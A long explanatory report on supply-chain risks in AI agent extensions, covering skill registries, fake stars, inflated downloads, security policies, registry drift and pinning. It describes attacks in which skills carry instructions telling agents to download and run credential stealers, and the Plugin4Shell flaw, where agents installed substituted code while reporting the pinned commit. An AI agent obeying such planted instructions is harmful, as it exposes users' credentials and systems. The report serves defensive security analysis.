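| Suspicious downloads | Critical | 0% | 10.9% |
| Careless handling of credentials | High | 5% | 7.1% |
| Reading content from strangers | Medium | 9% | 17.7% |
| Changes to system services | Medium | 3% | 7.6% |

If the 100 popular skills had critical findings at ClawHub's rate, about 13 would have had one, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million. Chance therefore doesn't explain the difference, but popularity may not be the cause. The study compared popular skills on Skills.sh with all skills on ClawHub, and it did not scan the rest of Skills.sh. ClawHub's figures also include skills that it had already removed, and one attacker had uploaded more than 40 similar skills.

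The zeros are less convincing because the researchers also used the same 100 skills as examples of legitimate software, to show that their critical detectors raise no false alarms. If they adjusted the detectors until none of these skills set them off, the popular skills would almost inevitably have scored zero. The later comparison of marketplace scanners by Holzbauer and colleagues offers some independent support. In it, Snyk's scanner flagged 7.7% of the Skills.sh skills it examined, though that figure may include less serious findings.

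Obvious malware is plausibly rarer among a registry's long-standing favourites than among its newest uploads, because large-scale theft is hard to hide for long. The gap was much smaller for careless handling of credentials, an unintentional flaw that can go unnoticed for years. Even so, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise users not to treat popularity as a sign of safety. Many of the malicious skills they saw had considerable download counts before ClawHub removed them, and anyone can inflate those counts.

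### Bought stars

Sellers openly offer GitHub stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that searches the public record of who starred what for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, does almost nothing else and then becomes inactive. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of them starring each repository within the same 30 days.

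Between July 2019 and December 2024, about 1.8% of GitHub's stars (6.0 million of 326 million) fitted one of these patterns. The researchers then looked for repositories with a sudden surge of suspected stars that made up a large part of their total, to avoid blaming projects that fake accounts had starred only as camouflage. They found 18,617. The problem peaked in July 2024, when fake-star campaigns involved 16.7% of repositories that gained at least 50 stars that month.

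These stars are only suspected fakes, because GitHub alone has the private data, such as network addresses, that could settle individual cases. But there is good reason to think most of them are fake. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of starred repositories. The tool also found 81% of the repositories in a malware campaign that another team had documented.

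Most of the deleted repositories seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, which a user looking for an MCP server is unlikely to come across. Only 229 of the repositories were linked to packages in a registry such as npm or PyPI, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. But among the surviving repositories that weren't spam or malware, AI projects were the largest group. The data also end a month after Anthropic released MCP and long before skills existed, so the 16.7% isn't a usable estimate for agent extensions.

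There is little newer evidence on AI software. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a July study of open-source frameworks for running several agents together, flagged a star if at least two warning signs applied, such as a brand-new account, an empty profile or an hour in which the repository gained 50 or more stars. For Langflow, most flagged stars came from accounts that starred it the day they joined GitHub. This pattern is suspicious, but a popular post or video can also bring many new users to a project within an hour, and the researchers don't claim to have shown manipulation. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for MCP servers or skills.

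He et al. estimate that a 1% increase in fake stars is associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, about a fifth of the increase associated with real stars. After two months, the association turns slightly negative. These estimates come from observing projects that chose to buy stars, which may differ from other projects in many ways.

In an experiment, Shen and Sood randomly chose 100 of 622 new Python packages from April 2023 and asked acquaintances to star them. For 25 of the 100, they also bought 50 stars each. Compared with packages they left alone, the median package gained 19 extra stars when only acquaintances starred it and 69 when they also bought stars. Three months later, they detected no effect on downloads or any other activity. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count of randomly chosen packages from about 20 to 100, and again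 detected no effect.

This is reassuring about small purchases of stars, but the researchers say larger ones could still have an effect. A developer may well ignore the difference between 0 and 69 stars but notice the difference between 50 and 5,000. The purchases were also too small to put a package on GitHub's list of trending projects, so the experiment tested only whether the star count itself impressed people.

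### Inflated downloads on ClawHub

Fake downloads can do more damage on ClawHub, because the registry has used download counts to rank search results. Researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated this when the registry was still called ClawdHub, by raising the count of a test skill with a hidden backdoor to more than 4,000, which made it the most downloaded skill on the site. O'Reilly told The Stack that the registry didn't limit repeated requests or check for multiple downloads by the same person.

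The security company Silverfort later found another way to fake download counts. Its *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw in the ClawHub function that records downloads, which let anyone push a skill up the search results. According to VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts*, Silverfort's test skill for Outlook reached first place in its category. The skill sent a small amount of data back to the researchers, and users' agents ran it about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities.

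The test had no comparison group, so some of those runs might have happened without the fake downloads. But it shows that fake downloads can also work through search ranking, which the experiments on Python packages didn't cover. A skill at the top of the search page can attract users who aren't impressed by its download count. OpenClaw's agents can also search the registry themselves, and the same ranking affects which skills they find, so a cautious user who ignores download counts may still get a skill promoted by fake downloads.

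A high count is weak evidence of safety, even when there is no proof of manipulation. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports that omnicogg, a malicious ClawHub skill, had more than 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks, over four times the median for the registry's skills six months after the March copy.

### How cloned skills reached 1.7 million installs

The largest known case of misleading popularity is the July 2026 campaign on Skills.sh. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to one GitHub account, which imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool.

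1. On 2 July the attacker created an organisation called getpaperclipai, a near-copy of the real name paperclipai, and copied the whole Paperclip repository into it, including its skills.
2. By 5 July the copied skills were on Skills.sh, and one of them already showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the legitimate ones.
3. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program collected passwords, access keys and other credentials. On the same day, the leading skill was eighth on the registry's list of trending skills, and six of the skills had 46,600 installs between them.
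4. By 2 August the total had passed 1.7 million. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

The 1.7 million figure from Skills.sh counts installs rather than people, and it combines several skills from one repository that refer to each other. Several of these skills had close to 300,000 installs each. If most people installed all the skills together, the total would represent about 300,000 installations, some of which could be repeats or automated. Zenity doesn't know how many people the campaign affected, and it doesn't say whether the attacker inflated the counts.

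The skills got their first installs while they were harmless, and the listings kept their install counts when the content changed. A user who arrived on 11 July saw a popular skill, but almost none of the people who had made it popular had tried the version on offer. The publisher's details were more useful, because the organisation was nine days old and its name didn't match the one on Paperclip's site.

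The campaign also directly tests the idea that many users will notice a problem. The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Amazon's automated scanner and an independent researcher reported one in under two hours, and the researcher reported the other within an hour, before either could gain a following. The skills had far more installs but stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. Systematic checks of new packages protected PyPI's users. Zenity found the malicious skills in much the same way, while running a large batch of skills through its own analysis. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that the company found dozens of other skills with malicious or dangerous behaviour.

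### The chance of a flaw and the number of people it would harm

Popularity is a much clearer guide to how many people a flaw would harm than to whether a server has one. Suppose a popular server has 50,000 users and a 2% chance of a serious flaw, while an obscure one has 50 users and a 10% chance. Each user of the popular server is one-fifth as likely to be exposed to a serious flaw, but the expected number of people exposed is 1,000 for the popular server (50,000 × 2%) and five for the obscure one (50 × 10%).

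A registry that can review only a few hundred extensions should therefore start with the popular ones, even if they are safer than average. TrendAI similarly combines stars with the number of issues to find the servers where a public disclosure would have the greatest effect. The result helps decide what to fix first, but it doesn't mean that a server with 80,000 stars is more dangerous to install than one with eight.

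The number of people who use an extension affects the risk of installing it only indirectly. Attackers have more to gain from finding a flaw in a popular extension or stealing its maintainer's credentials, but security companies are also more likely to examine it, and news of a problem spreads faster. No study of agent extensions has measured which of these effects is larger.

Suppose a user finds two receipt sorters of about the same size, one with 1,200 stars and the other with three. The stars are a reasonable tiebreaker for accidental flaws. They are much weaker evidence against malice, so the user should also look for signs of popularity that are harder to fake. According to He and colleagues, accounts in fake-star campaigns rarely report bugs, comment or contribute code, and 84% of the repositories the campaigns promoted were active for less than ten days. A long public history, which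 makes an author's record credible, is therefore a useful check on the stars too. If the current version came out yesterday, neither the stars nor that history is much evidence of what it contains.

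## What security policies and practice scores say about security

Some repositories have a security policy, a file called SECURITY.md that explains how to report a vulnerability and which versions still receive fixes. GitHub's *Adding a security policy to your repository* recommends including both. The file is needed because people usually report bugs on GitHub in the issue list, which is public. If someone posts an issue saying that a hostile file name can make receipt-sorter run commands, attackers can read about the flaw before Alice has fixed it. A policy directs the finder to a private email address or form instead.

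A security policy describes what happens after someone finds a flaw. It isn't evidence that anyone has looked for flaws, and an attacker publishing a malicious skill can copy GitHub's policy template in a minute.

### What policies contain and who asks for them

*On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues, 2025) examines 302 security policies from the repositories of Python packages. Of these, 94.4% gave a private way to report flaws, most often email, and 3% gave no reporting method.

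People don't always use the private route for reporting flaws. After 58 of the projects had set one up, 787 issues with a security label still appeared on their public lists. Some of these were probably not reports of new flaws, because the label also covers feature requests and the projects' own teams opened about a third of them.

Most ordinary packages have no security policy. *OpenSSF Scorecard* (Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues, 2022) found one for 3.2% of npm packages and 2.6% of PyPI packages in May 2022. A package without a policy file may still have a way to report vulnerabilities. Of 50 widely used packages that the researchers checked by hand, 11 had a different procedure, such as a separate bug database.

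Outsiders often ask open source projects to add a security policy file, SECURITY.md. Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, sampled 711 closed GitHub issues that mentioned the file and excluded 190 as irrelevant. Of the remaining 521, 414 (79.5%) asked the project to add the file or pointed out that it was missing.

That percentage is partly due to huntr.dev, a website that pays researchers for finding flaws in open-source software. Its users submitted 250 of the 414 requests, and without those the share would be 61%. Some of these researchers probably had a flaw to report and needed somewhere to send it, which is what a security policy is meant to provide.

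The median issue about SECURITY.md took seven days to close. This underestimates how long projects take to respond, because the sample excluded all issues that were still open. Kanaji and colleagues also report that issues with a link to more information closed two days sooner, but their test found no significant difference (p = 0.92).

### How Scorecard turns practices into a number

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a free tool called Scorecard that rates a repository's security practices. Its 18 standard checks each give a score from 0 to 10. These are four of them, as OpenSSF describes them in the tool's documentation:

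- Code-Review covers roughly the last 30 commits. One unreviewed change by a person costs seven points, and a second costs the other three. Reviews by AI don't count.
- Branch-Protection rewards settings that prevent people from rewriting the project's history or adding code without approval.
- Maintained gives full marks for about one commit a week over the past 90 days.
- Security-Policy gives six points for an email or web address, three for any other text, and one for typical wording about disclosure, such as a number of days.

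The overall score is a weighted average. A check counts 10 if OpenSSF considers the risk critical, 7.5 if high, 5 if medium and 2.5 if low. Checks without a clear result drop out of the calculation. Suppose Alice works on receipt-sorter alone and only six checks give a result:

| Check | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Review | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Branch-Protection | 7.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
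| Maintained | 7.5 | 10 | 75 |
| Vulnerabilities (known and unfixed) | 7.5 | 10 | 75 |
| Security-Policy | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| License | 2.5 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 37.5 | | 197.5 |

The overall score is 197.5 / 37.5, or about 5.3. If Alice adds a complete policy, the total rises by 50 and the score becomes 247.5 / 37.5 = 6.6, although the code hasn't changed. When all 18 checks are included, the weights add up to 105, so adding the policy raises the score by about half a point.

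The policy check is also very literal. The GitHub user hesreallyhim, in *add reporting links to SECURITY.md*, describes a policy for a Proton Pass MCP server that scored 4 because it had the right text but no address. The developer added two links without changing the wording, which should raise the score to 10 under the published rules. One link opens the private reporting form, so the change does help people report flaws, but Scorecard can't measure whether anyone reads the reports.

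OpenSSF gives mixed guidance on Scorecard's overall score. Its best-practices site warns that a low score can mean a repository is more vulnerable to attack than others. But Scorecard's own description says that projects can reach the same score in many ways, so the total doesn't show which practices a project follows. Someone using Scorecard to choose an extension should therefore read the results of the individual checks.

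### Projects with and without a policy

Kancharoendee and colleagues also ran Scorecard on 679 repositories of Python packages, 303 with a security policy and 376 without. The projects with a policy did better on most practices.

| Scorecard result (average) | With a policy | Without a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 5.93 | 3.95 |
| Maintained | 7.49 | 4.04 |
| Uses a tool that proposes dependency updates | 7.02 | 3.19 |
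| Uses automated code analysis | 3.57 | 1.06 |
| Branch-Protection | 3.53 | 1.69 |
| Vulnerabilities | 7.45 | 7.43 |

The comparison of overall scores may be circular, since Scorecard normally gives points for having a security policy. The researchers excluded the policy check from their list of practices but didn't make clear whether they also removed it from the overall score. Applying the official weights to the ten listed practices gives averages of about 6.1 and 4.5, a difference of 1.6 points. Most of the original 2.0-point gap therefore comes from practices other than the policy.

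They conclude that projects without a policy tend to be less secure, but they mainly measured the projects' practices. Only the Vulnerabilities check counts known flaws, deducting a point for each unfixed one, and projects with and without a policy scored practically the same on it (p = 0.95). With samples of this size, a true difference of more than about 0.6 points is unlikely.

Even this is weak evidence of how many flaws the developers had introduced, because the check stops counting a flaw once somebody fixes it and also counts flaws in dependencies. Every package in the sample had at least one published advisory, so the study can't show whether projects with a policy are more likely to have no advisories.

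### Higher scores and more reported vulnerabilities

Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) tested the link between security practices and vulnerabilities more directly in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* They took 2,422 packages with known vulnerabilities (1,833 from npm and 589 from PyPI) and tried to predict how many each had from its Scorecard results.

Maintenance, code review, branch protection and having a security policy ranked highly in their models. Pinning dependencies did too, but the researchers withdrew it because Scorecard's check ignored the files in which npm and PyPI packages usually declare their dependencies.

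The best of the four models explained only 12% of the variation in the number of vulnerabilities. Two others explained 9% and 11%, and the fourth did slightly worse than guessing the average for every package.

Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Each additional point was associated with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, so a package scoring 8 would have about two more than one scoring 4. But the score explained only 4% of the variation in reported vulnerabilities, so this association would be a poor reason to prefer low-scoring packages.

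Zahan and colleagues' results don't support their claim that adopting the four practices will improve a package's security. A practice can be important in a model of this kind because packages that follow it tend to have more reported vulnerabilities, and the result for the overall score suggests that this was true of some of the four.

### Reporting bias

The most likely explanation is reporting bias, since projects that look for flaws and accept reports record more of them. Suppose one project has 10 flaws, and its careful maintainers and outside researchers find and publish 60% of them. Another has 30 flaws, but few people look for them, and only 10% become public. The first project has six recorded vulnerabilities and the second has three, even though the second has three times as many flaws. The second also has 27 unreported flaws, compared with four in the first.

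The gap between actual and recorded vulnerabilities can be much larger than this. Zahan and colleagues cite a study that found 1,047 vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system, using five detection methods. OpenMRS had 11 CVEs at the time.

Good practices can increase the number of recorded vulnerabilities. A security policy makes reporting easier, and a maintainer who publishes an advisory for every fix records vulnerabilities that a less careful maintainer would not. The packages in the 2022 study averaged 72 million downloads a year, and that popularity may also have brought more scrutiny. The study didn't adjust for this, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from reporting bias.

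Another weakness is that Scorecard mainly measured activity in the previous 90 days, whereas the vulnerabilities could date from any point in a package's lifetime. Some projects may have adopted a practice because of an earlier flaw.

### A larger study with the opposite result

In *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, Zahan and Williams (2025) tried to fix these problems by studying 146,951 npm repositories and adjusting for downloads, age, size, number of contributors and number of dependencies. This time, higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities. The paper reports a decrease of 1.4 vulnerabilities per point, but models of this type normally give results on a logarithmic scale. The 1.4 may therefore not be a count of vulnerabilities, so the direction of the relationship is safer to quote than its size.

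The two studies can both be right because they counted different sets of vulnerabilities. The 2022 study counted every vulnerability ever reported in the package itself, while the 2025 study counted those still unfixed, including ones in dependencies. A well-run project can have many past advisories and hardly any open ones, because its maintainers accept reports and install updates.

Part of the newer result is circular, however, because Zahan and Williams took their counts from Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check, which normally counts towards the overall score, and they don't describe removing it. In a repository without automated workflows, about ten checks give a result, with a total weight of 57.5. Ten open vulnerabilities would then lower the overall score by 75 / 57.5, or 1.3 points, whatever the project's other practices. That is a large drop, given that about 90% of the repositories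 scored 3.6 or less.

The results for individual practices avoid this problem. Projects with better scores for maintenance, branch protection and pinned dependencies had fewer open vulnerabilities than similar projects with lower scores, but projects with more code review had more open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams suggest this is because reviewers find more flaws. However, a flaw that a reviewer catches before release wouldn't normally appear in a public database, so this is at best part of the explanation.

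They also measured how long packages kept using a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version came out. Only about 22,000 packages had the necessary data. Higher scores were associated with shorter delays in one analysis but with longer delays in a comparison of matched projects. Better practices tended to benefit larger and newer projects but not small, old ones.

### How far this applies to agent extensions

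Nobody appears to have published Scorecard results for a large sample of MCP servers, skills or plugins, or compared extensions that have a security policy with ones that don't. The closest evidence is from Shi and colleagues, who searched the repositories of 100 MCP servers and found 25 security advisories and 147 public issues containing words such as "security" or "vulnerability". Many of the issues may be ordinary discussion, and these counts have the same reporting bias as the npm counts.

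The npm results are most relevant to a local MCP server that is an npm package with its own repository. As with other npm packages, its dependencies go out of date and an active maintainer can update them. Reporting bias is probably stronger for MCP servers than for the packages in these studies, because most servers are newer and fewer people have examined them.

Scorecard's scores apply less well to agent extensions. A repository less than 90 days old can't pass the Maintained check, however active its author is, and many extensions are that young. A developer working alone gets 0 for code review, even if Claude reviews every change. Both results are reasonable warnings that a project has no track record or second reviewer, but these checks would give low scores to a large share of extensions and do little to distinguish careful authors from careless ones.

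Like a star count, the score applies to a whole repository, so even a neglected skill in it gets the same score. None of the 18 checks examines the instructions in SKILL.md or the descriptions of an MCP server's tools. A skill with instructions to upload the user's spreadsheet could therefore score as well as a harmless one.

These studies also didn't test whether policies or scores predict malice, and there is little reason to expect that they do. Someone who clones an entire repository, as the attacker did with Paperclip, also copies any security policy it contains.

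Some Scorecard checks do relate to the risk of an attacker taking over an honest project. The Branch-Protection check gives a higher score to projects that require a second person to approve changes, which limits what a thief can do with one stolen account. The Dangerous-Workflow check looks for automated jobs that insert text from strangers into a command. Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues built a test repository with this weakness and took control of the machine running the job by opening an issue with a command in its title. Scorecard identified the vulnerable line.

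The check's documentation covers text that goes directly into a script, so the check might well miss an attack like the one on Cline, in which an issue title went to an AI agent. Branch protection would not have stopped Cline's unauthorised release, because the thief published directly to npm.

### What a policy helps to predict

A security policy is more useful for predicting how a project will handle a vulnerability report than how many flaws it has, though the evidence for this is indirect. Projects with a policy scored much higher for maintenance, so someone is more likely to be available when a report arrives. Zahan and Williams also found that npm projects with better policy scores tended to update their dependencies sooner. Neither study measured whether projects with a policy respond faster to people who report flaws.

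The project's published advisories, which GitHub lists on the same Security tab, are better evidence because they show how the maintainers handled earlier reports. Suppose one receipt sorter has a policy with a private reporting form and two past advisories, each with a fix released within a week, while another of similar size has no policy and no advisories. The first looks worse if you only count advisories, but its maintainers have shown that they fix flaws, and the second may never have had a serious review. The first is the better choice for someone who will be opening receipts from strangers for years, as long as they install the fixed version.

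## Installing an extension and controlling later changes

The checks a user makes before installing an extension apply only to that version on that day. The dependency list, scan report and script they reviewed may all be out of date after the next release, but their approval usually carries over to the new version. Users can decide which changes to accept without a review, and they can limit the damage the extension could do if a bad change gets through.

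### How often registry entries change

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan compares successive versions of servers in the official MCP Registry. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed at least one of these: the description, the packages or the addresses of remote servers.

| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
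| Added a package | 991 | 11.1% |
| Added a remote address | 924 | 10.4% |
| Removed a package | 840 | 9.4% |
| Removed a remote address | 586 | 6.6% |
| Moved a remote address to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

About 3,600 of the servers (40.6%) had at least one silent drift, a change to the entry's description or destination while its name and identifiers stayed the same. About 90% of these servers had a rewritten description. Every rewritten description counts as silent drift, though many of the new ones may just be clearer.

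The 370 moves to another host are more worrying, because a hostile takeover could look like this in the registry. A company changing its hosting provider would look the same, and the registry records nothing that would distinguish the two. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine. A move mainly affects new users, because users whose configuration already contains the old address keep using it unless their software looks the server up again.

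Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 3.42). If 7% of servers without drift had such a finding, about 18% of those with drift would. Kraishan attributes both to disorganised development. But the comparison doesn't adjust for size, age or number of versions. A project with thirty versions has had more chances to change its description than one with two, and larger projects get more alerts anyway. Drift is a good reason to look at a server's code again, but it is not evidence of an attack.

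Among the servers that changed, the median time from first publication to first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, but this doesn't follow, because people can install a server long after it is published. Many of these changes were probably developers correcting a new entry, which someone installing the server three months later would never notice.

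Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, gives a better estimate of how quickly a check goes out of date. Bharti followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026. Of the entries listed on a given day, 11.9% had changed within 30 days and 19.1% within 89 days, though the second figure is based on far fewer starting dates. Descriptions changed more slowly, with 3.3% changing within 30 days.

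Kraishan's 51.1% is higher than Bharti's 19.1% largely because it leaves out the 12,743 servers that had published only one version. Of all 21,643 servers, 21% changed, which is close to Bharti's figure, although the periods and definitions differ.

Changes are also concentrated in a few servers. Three quarters of the servers that Bharti could follow for long enough never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If every server had been equally likely to change each day, regardless of earlier changes, about 36% would have changed within a month (1 − 0.9853^30), three times the measured share.

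It works better to store a fingerprint of each registry entry, recheck the entry whenever its fingerprint changes, and recheck the whole catalogue from time to time than to recheck only the servers that have changed most in the past, as someone with limited time might. When Bharti tested the latter approach on registry descriptions, rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had any earlier change to rank them by.

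Both studies covered only the registry's own text. The registry's description is a summary of at most 100 characters and is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. Neither study shows how often the tools themselves change.

### The case for pinning and the case for updating

npm accepts many updates by default. When a developer adds a package, npm normally records a range such as "^1.2.0", which allows any version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. A repair released as 1.2.1 arrives with the next installation, and so does a malicious 1.2.1.

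On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a compromised npm account to publish malicious versions of the axios library (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*). These versions added a dependency that installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control the computer. An extension pinned to an earlier version of axios would not have fetched them. But *Skills Are Not Islands* found that 3,345 of the 3,413 skills that depend on axios do so only through other dependencies, so their users would have needed a lockfile that covers transitive dependencies.

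Pinning an earlier version of postmark-mcp also blocked the malicious one. But with pinning, old flaws stay in place until someone changes the pin.

He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, measured both effects by reconstructing how npm would have chosen the dependencies of a large sample of packages and repositories over twelve months. They then estimated what would have happened if each project had pinned its direct dependencies. As expected, pinning left projects with more outdated and vulnerable dependencies. Surprisingly, it also increased exposure to malicious updates in projects with 498 or more direct and transitive dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories.

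The paper attributes this to the way npm resolves version conflicts. If a project pins one version of a library and another package needs a different one, npm installs both. Each copy can bring in its own dependencies, which can still update. In a large project, the risk from the extra packages could outweigh the protection from pinning.

This result concerns only the pinning of direct dependencies, so it is narrower than the title. A lockfile also fixes the transitive ones, but He and colleagues point out that generating a new lockfile lets in the latest versions again, and that a package can't pass its lockfile on to the projects that install it. The second limit matters for MCP servers because, when a user starts an npm server at an exact version with npx, the server's libraries may still change even though its own code is fixed. This probably explains why pinned servers in Corelight's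 tests still pulled in new dependencies.

Hao He and colleagues argue for protecting the whole npm ecosystem. In their simulation, pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction could reach 75% if npm let packages pass all their pinned dependencies on to their users. An individual user can't make these changes but can install from their own lockfile.

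### Waiting before an update

A user can also accept new versions automatically once they have been public for several days. npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv offer such a waiting period, often called a cooldown. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, has offered one since July 2025. The wait gives scanners and researchers time to find a malicious release and the registry time to remove it.

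Past attacks suggest that waiting before installing a new version often works for packages. Cline withdrew its unauthorised release after eight hours, and the two malicious PyPI packages from July 2026 were reported within two hours. But the cloned Paperclip skills stayed on Skills.sh for three weeks after they turned malicious, so a seven-day wait would not have stopped them. A delay helps only if somebody examines new versions in the meantime, and skill registries do this less reliably than PyPI.

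Much of the detection would continue even if everyone waited to install new packages, because automated scanners examine packages when they appear. Having everyone wait would be a serious problem if victims were the main source of reports.

Developers who use a cooldown to delay Dependabot updates usually set it to seven days. Tanaka and colleagues looked at 251 Dependabot configurations with a cooldown, each for one type of package in one repository. Of the 97.2% with a general delay, 64.3% used seven days. The study didn't test whether seven days is enough. It also found a repository whose developer had written "default: 4" instead of "default-days: 4". Dependabot ignored the setting and delayed nothing, so a new cooldown is worth testing.

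The following invented timeline shows how each policy would affect receipt-sorter, which reads PDFs using the fontmap library. All three users install receipt-sorter on 1 June with fontmap 2.1.

| Date | Event | Automatic updates | Pinned, with a review every three months | Automatic updates after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | A thief publishes malicious version 2.2, and PyPI removes it after eight hours | Installs 2.2 if the skill runs during those hours | Keeps 2.1 | Keeps 2.1 |
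| 1 August | An advisory reveals the font flaw in 2.1, and version 2.3 fixes it | Installs 2.3 at the next run | Keeps the flawed 2.1 | Keeps the flawed 2.1 |
| 8 August | Version 2.3 is seven days old | Has 2.3 | Keeps the flawed 2.1 | Installs 2.3 |
| 1 September | The scheduled review takes place | Has 2.3 | Installs 2.3 | Has 2.3 |

The user with automatic updates gets the repair first but may also run the thief's code. Pinning prevents that but leaves the user with a publicly known flaw for 31 days. The third user, who waits before updating, has the flaw for seven days, but would have installed the malicious version on 8 July if it had gone unnoticed for ten days.

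The pinned user could do much better by following fontmap's advisories and installing version 2.3 on 1 August. It is worth checking that the advisory itself names 2.3 as the fix, since a thief can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

For a local extension, it is usually better to pin every version, follow the advisories and install fixes deliberately. Malicious code can run as soon as it arrives, whereas few known flaws in the dependencies of ClawHub skills were reachable. But on a server that strangers can connect to, a week may be too long to leave a known flaw unfixed. In both cases, scanning for known vulnerabilities has to come before pinning, because many skills are already vulnerable when first published and pinning them would preserve the problem.

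### What a pin has to cover

A version number identifies an extension's code less reliably than many users expect. In the Cursor incident, for example, the malicious add-on had the same name and version as Anthropic's release.

| What can change | What to fix or record | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Files of a skill or plugin | The commit hash, or a fingerprint of the folder | Outside pages that the instructions tell the agent to read |
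| Packages | A lockfile with exact versions and fingerprints | Software that a script downloads in some other way |
| Remote server | The host name in its address | The code that the operator runs there |
| Tool descriptions | A fingerprint of each tool's name, description and parameters | What the tool does when the agent calls it |

A commit hash identifies one exact state of a repository. It is a better choice than a branch or version label, because the repository's owner can move either of those to different code.

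Kraishan recommends that the user's software store each package's fingerprint and each remote server's host name at first use, and warn the user if either changes. This gives no protection if the server was malicious from the start. Kraishan also wants the registry to keep a version history of tool definitions and to require fresh consent before a server moves to another host. Until the registry keeps that history, users have to save the tool descriptions themselves or find an application that does so.

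Some instructions bypass pins. A common example tells the agent to download a script from a website and run it immediately, so the result depends on what the website serves that day. Air Security's demonstration skill worked similarly. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* estimates that 910 ClawHub skills contain risky installation instructions in SKILL.md, compared with about 40 that have them in an installation script. An agent may not follow these instructions, but someone who checks only the installation script will miss most of them. It is safer to download the software once, check it and replace the instruction with a reference to the saved copy.

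### How Plugin4Shell got past pinned commits

Pins are only useful if the installer checks them. On 17 September 2026, Air Security (AIR) disclosed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI failed to do this. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, a repository owner could replace a reviewed plugin with different code while the pin still appeared intact.

The attack worked as follows in three of the agents:

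1. A marketplace reviews a plugin and records its commit hash, a string of 40 characters.
2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch with the same 40 characters as its name. They put different code on the branch and make it the repository's default.
3. The agent asks the version-control program git for that string. Git finds both a branch and a commit, and chooses the branch.
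4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned commit.

Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then selected the code to install by a temporary name, FETCH_HEAD, which an attacker could also give to a branch. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix takes one line of code. After fetching a plugin, the agent has to check which commit it has and stop if that differs from the pinned one.

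| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No reported fix as of late September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared these responses with the vendors' pages on 27 September. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention the fix, and Digital Matters found no CVE number for the flaw. A company that decides what to update from release notes or CVE alerts could easily have missed the fix.

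The attack requires control of the plugin's repository, so pinning still protected users from anyone without that control. AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the first version of the attack needs a plugin hosted elsewhere, although GitHub's restriction doesn't protect Gemini CLI users. AIR says millions of agents were vulnerable, but that figure is the number of people who use these products, not the number of plugins an attacker could have replaced. The company also sells a marketplace and a filter that it describes as unaffected. The missing check was still a real flaw, and two vendors changed their software because of it.

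Users can compare the installed commit with the pinned one themselves if the plugin's folder still contains its git data. Running `git rev-parse HEAD` in that folder prints the installed commit. If the two differ, the user should not start the agent with that plugin enabled.

### Lockfiles for skills

An ordinary lockfile records packages but not the other skills that a skill calls. If receipt-sorter uses currency-helper for foreign receipts, a full record must include currency-helper's exact version, all its dependencies and a fingerprint of its SKILL.md.

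MCPShield records only fingerprints of MCP server configurations, in a file called mcp.lock.json, so that later modifications can be detected. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* proposes a more ambitious lockfile as part of a tool called SkillFortify, which finds compatible versions and takes account of what each skill may do.

Suppose receipt-sorter accepts currency-helper 1.2 or later, but version 1.3 requests network access that the user has forbidden. SkillFortify translates the choice into true-or-false statements, such as "version 1.2 is installed", and rules that a valid installation must satisfy. A program called a SAT solver then looks for a combination that breaks none of the rules, and here it would choose version 1.2. The lockfile records the result along with the version rules, the permission limits, a trust score and the outcome of the security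 analysis.

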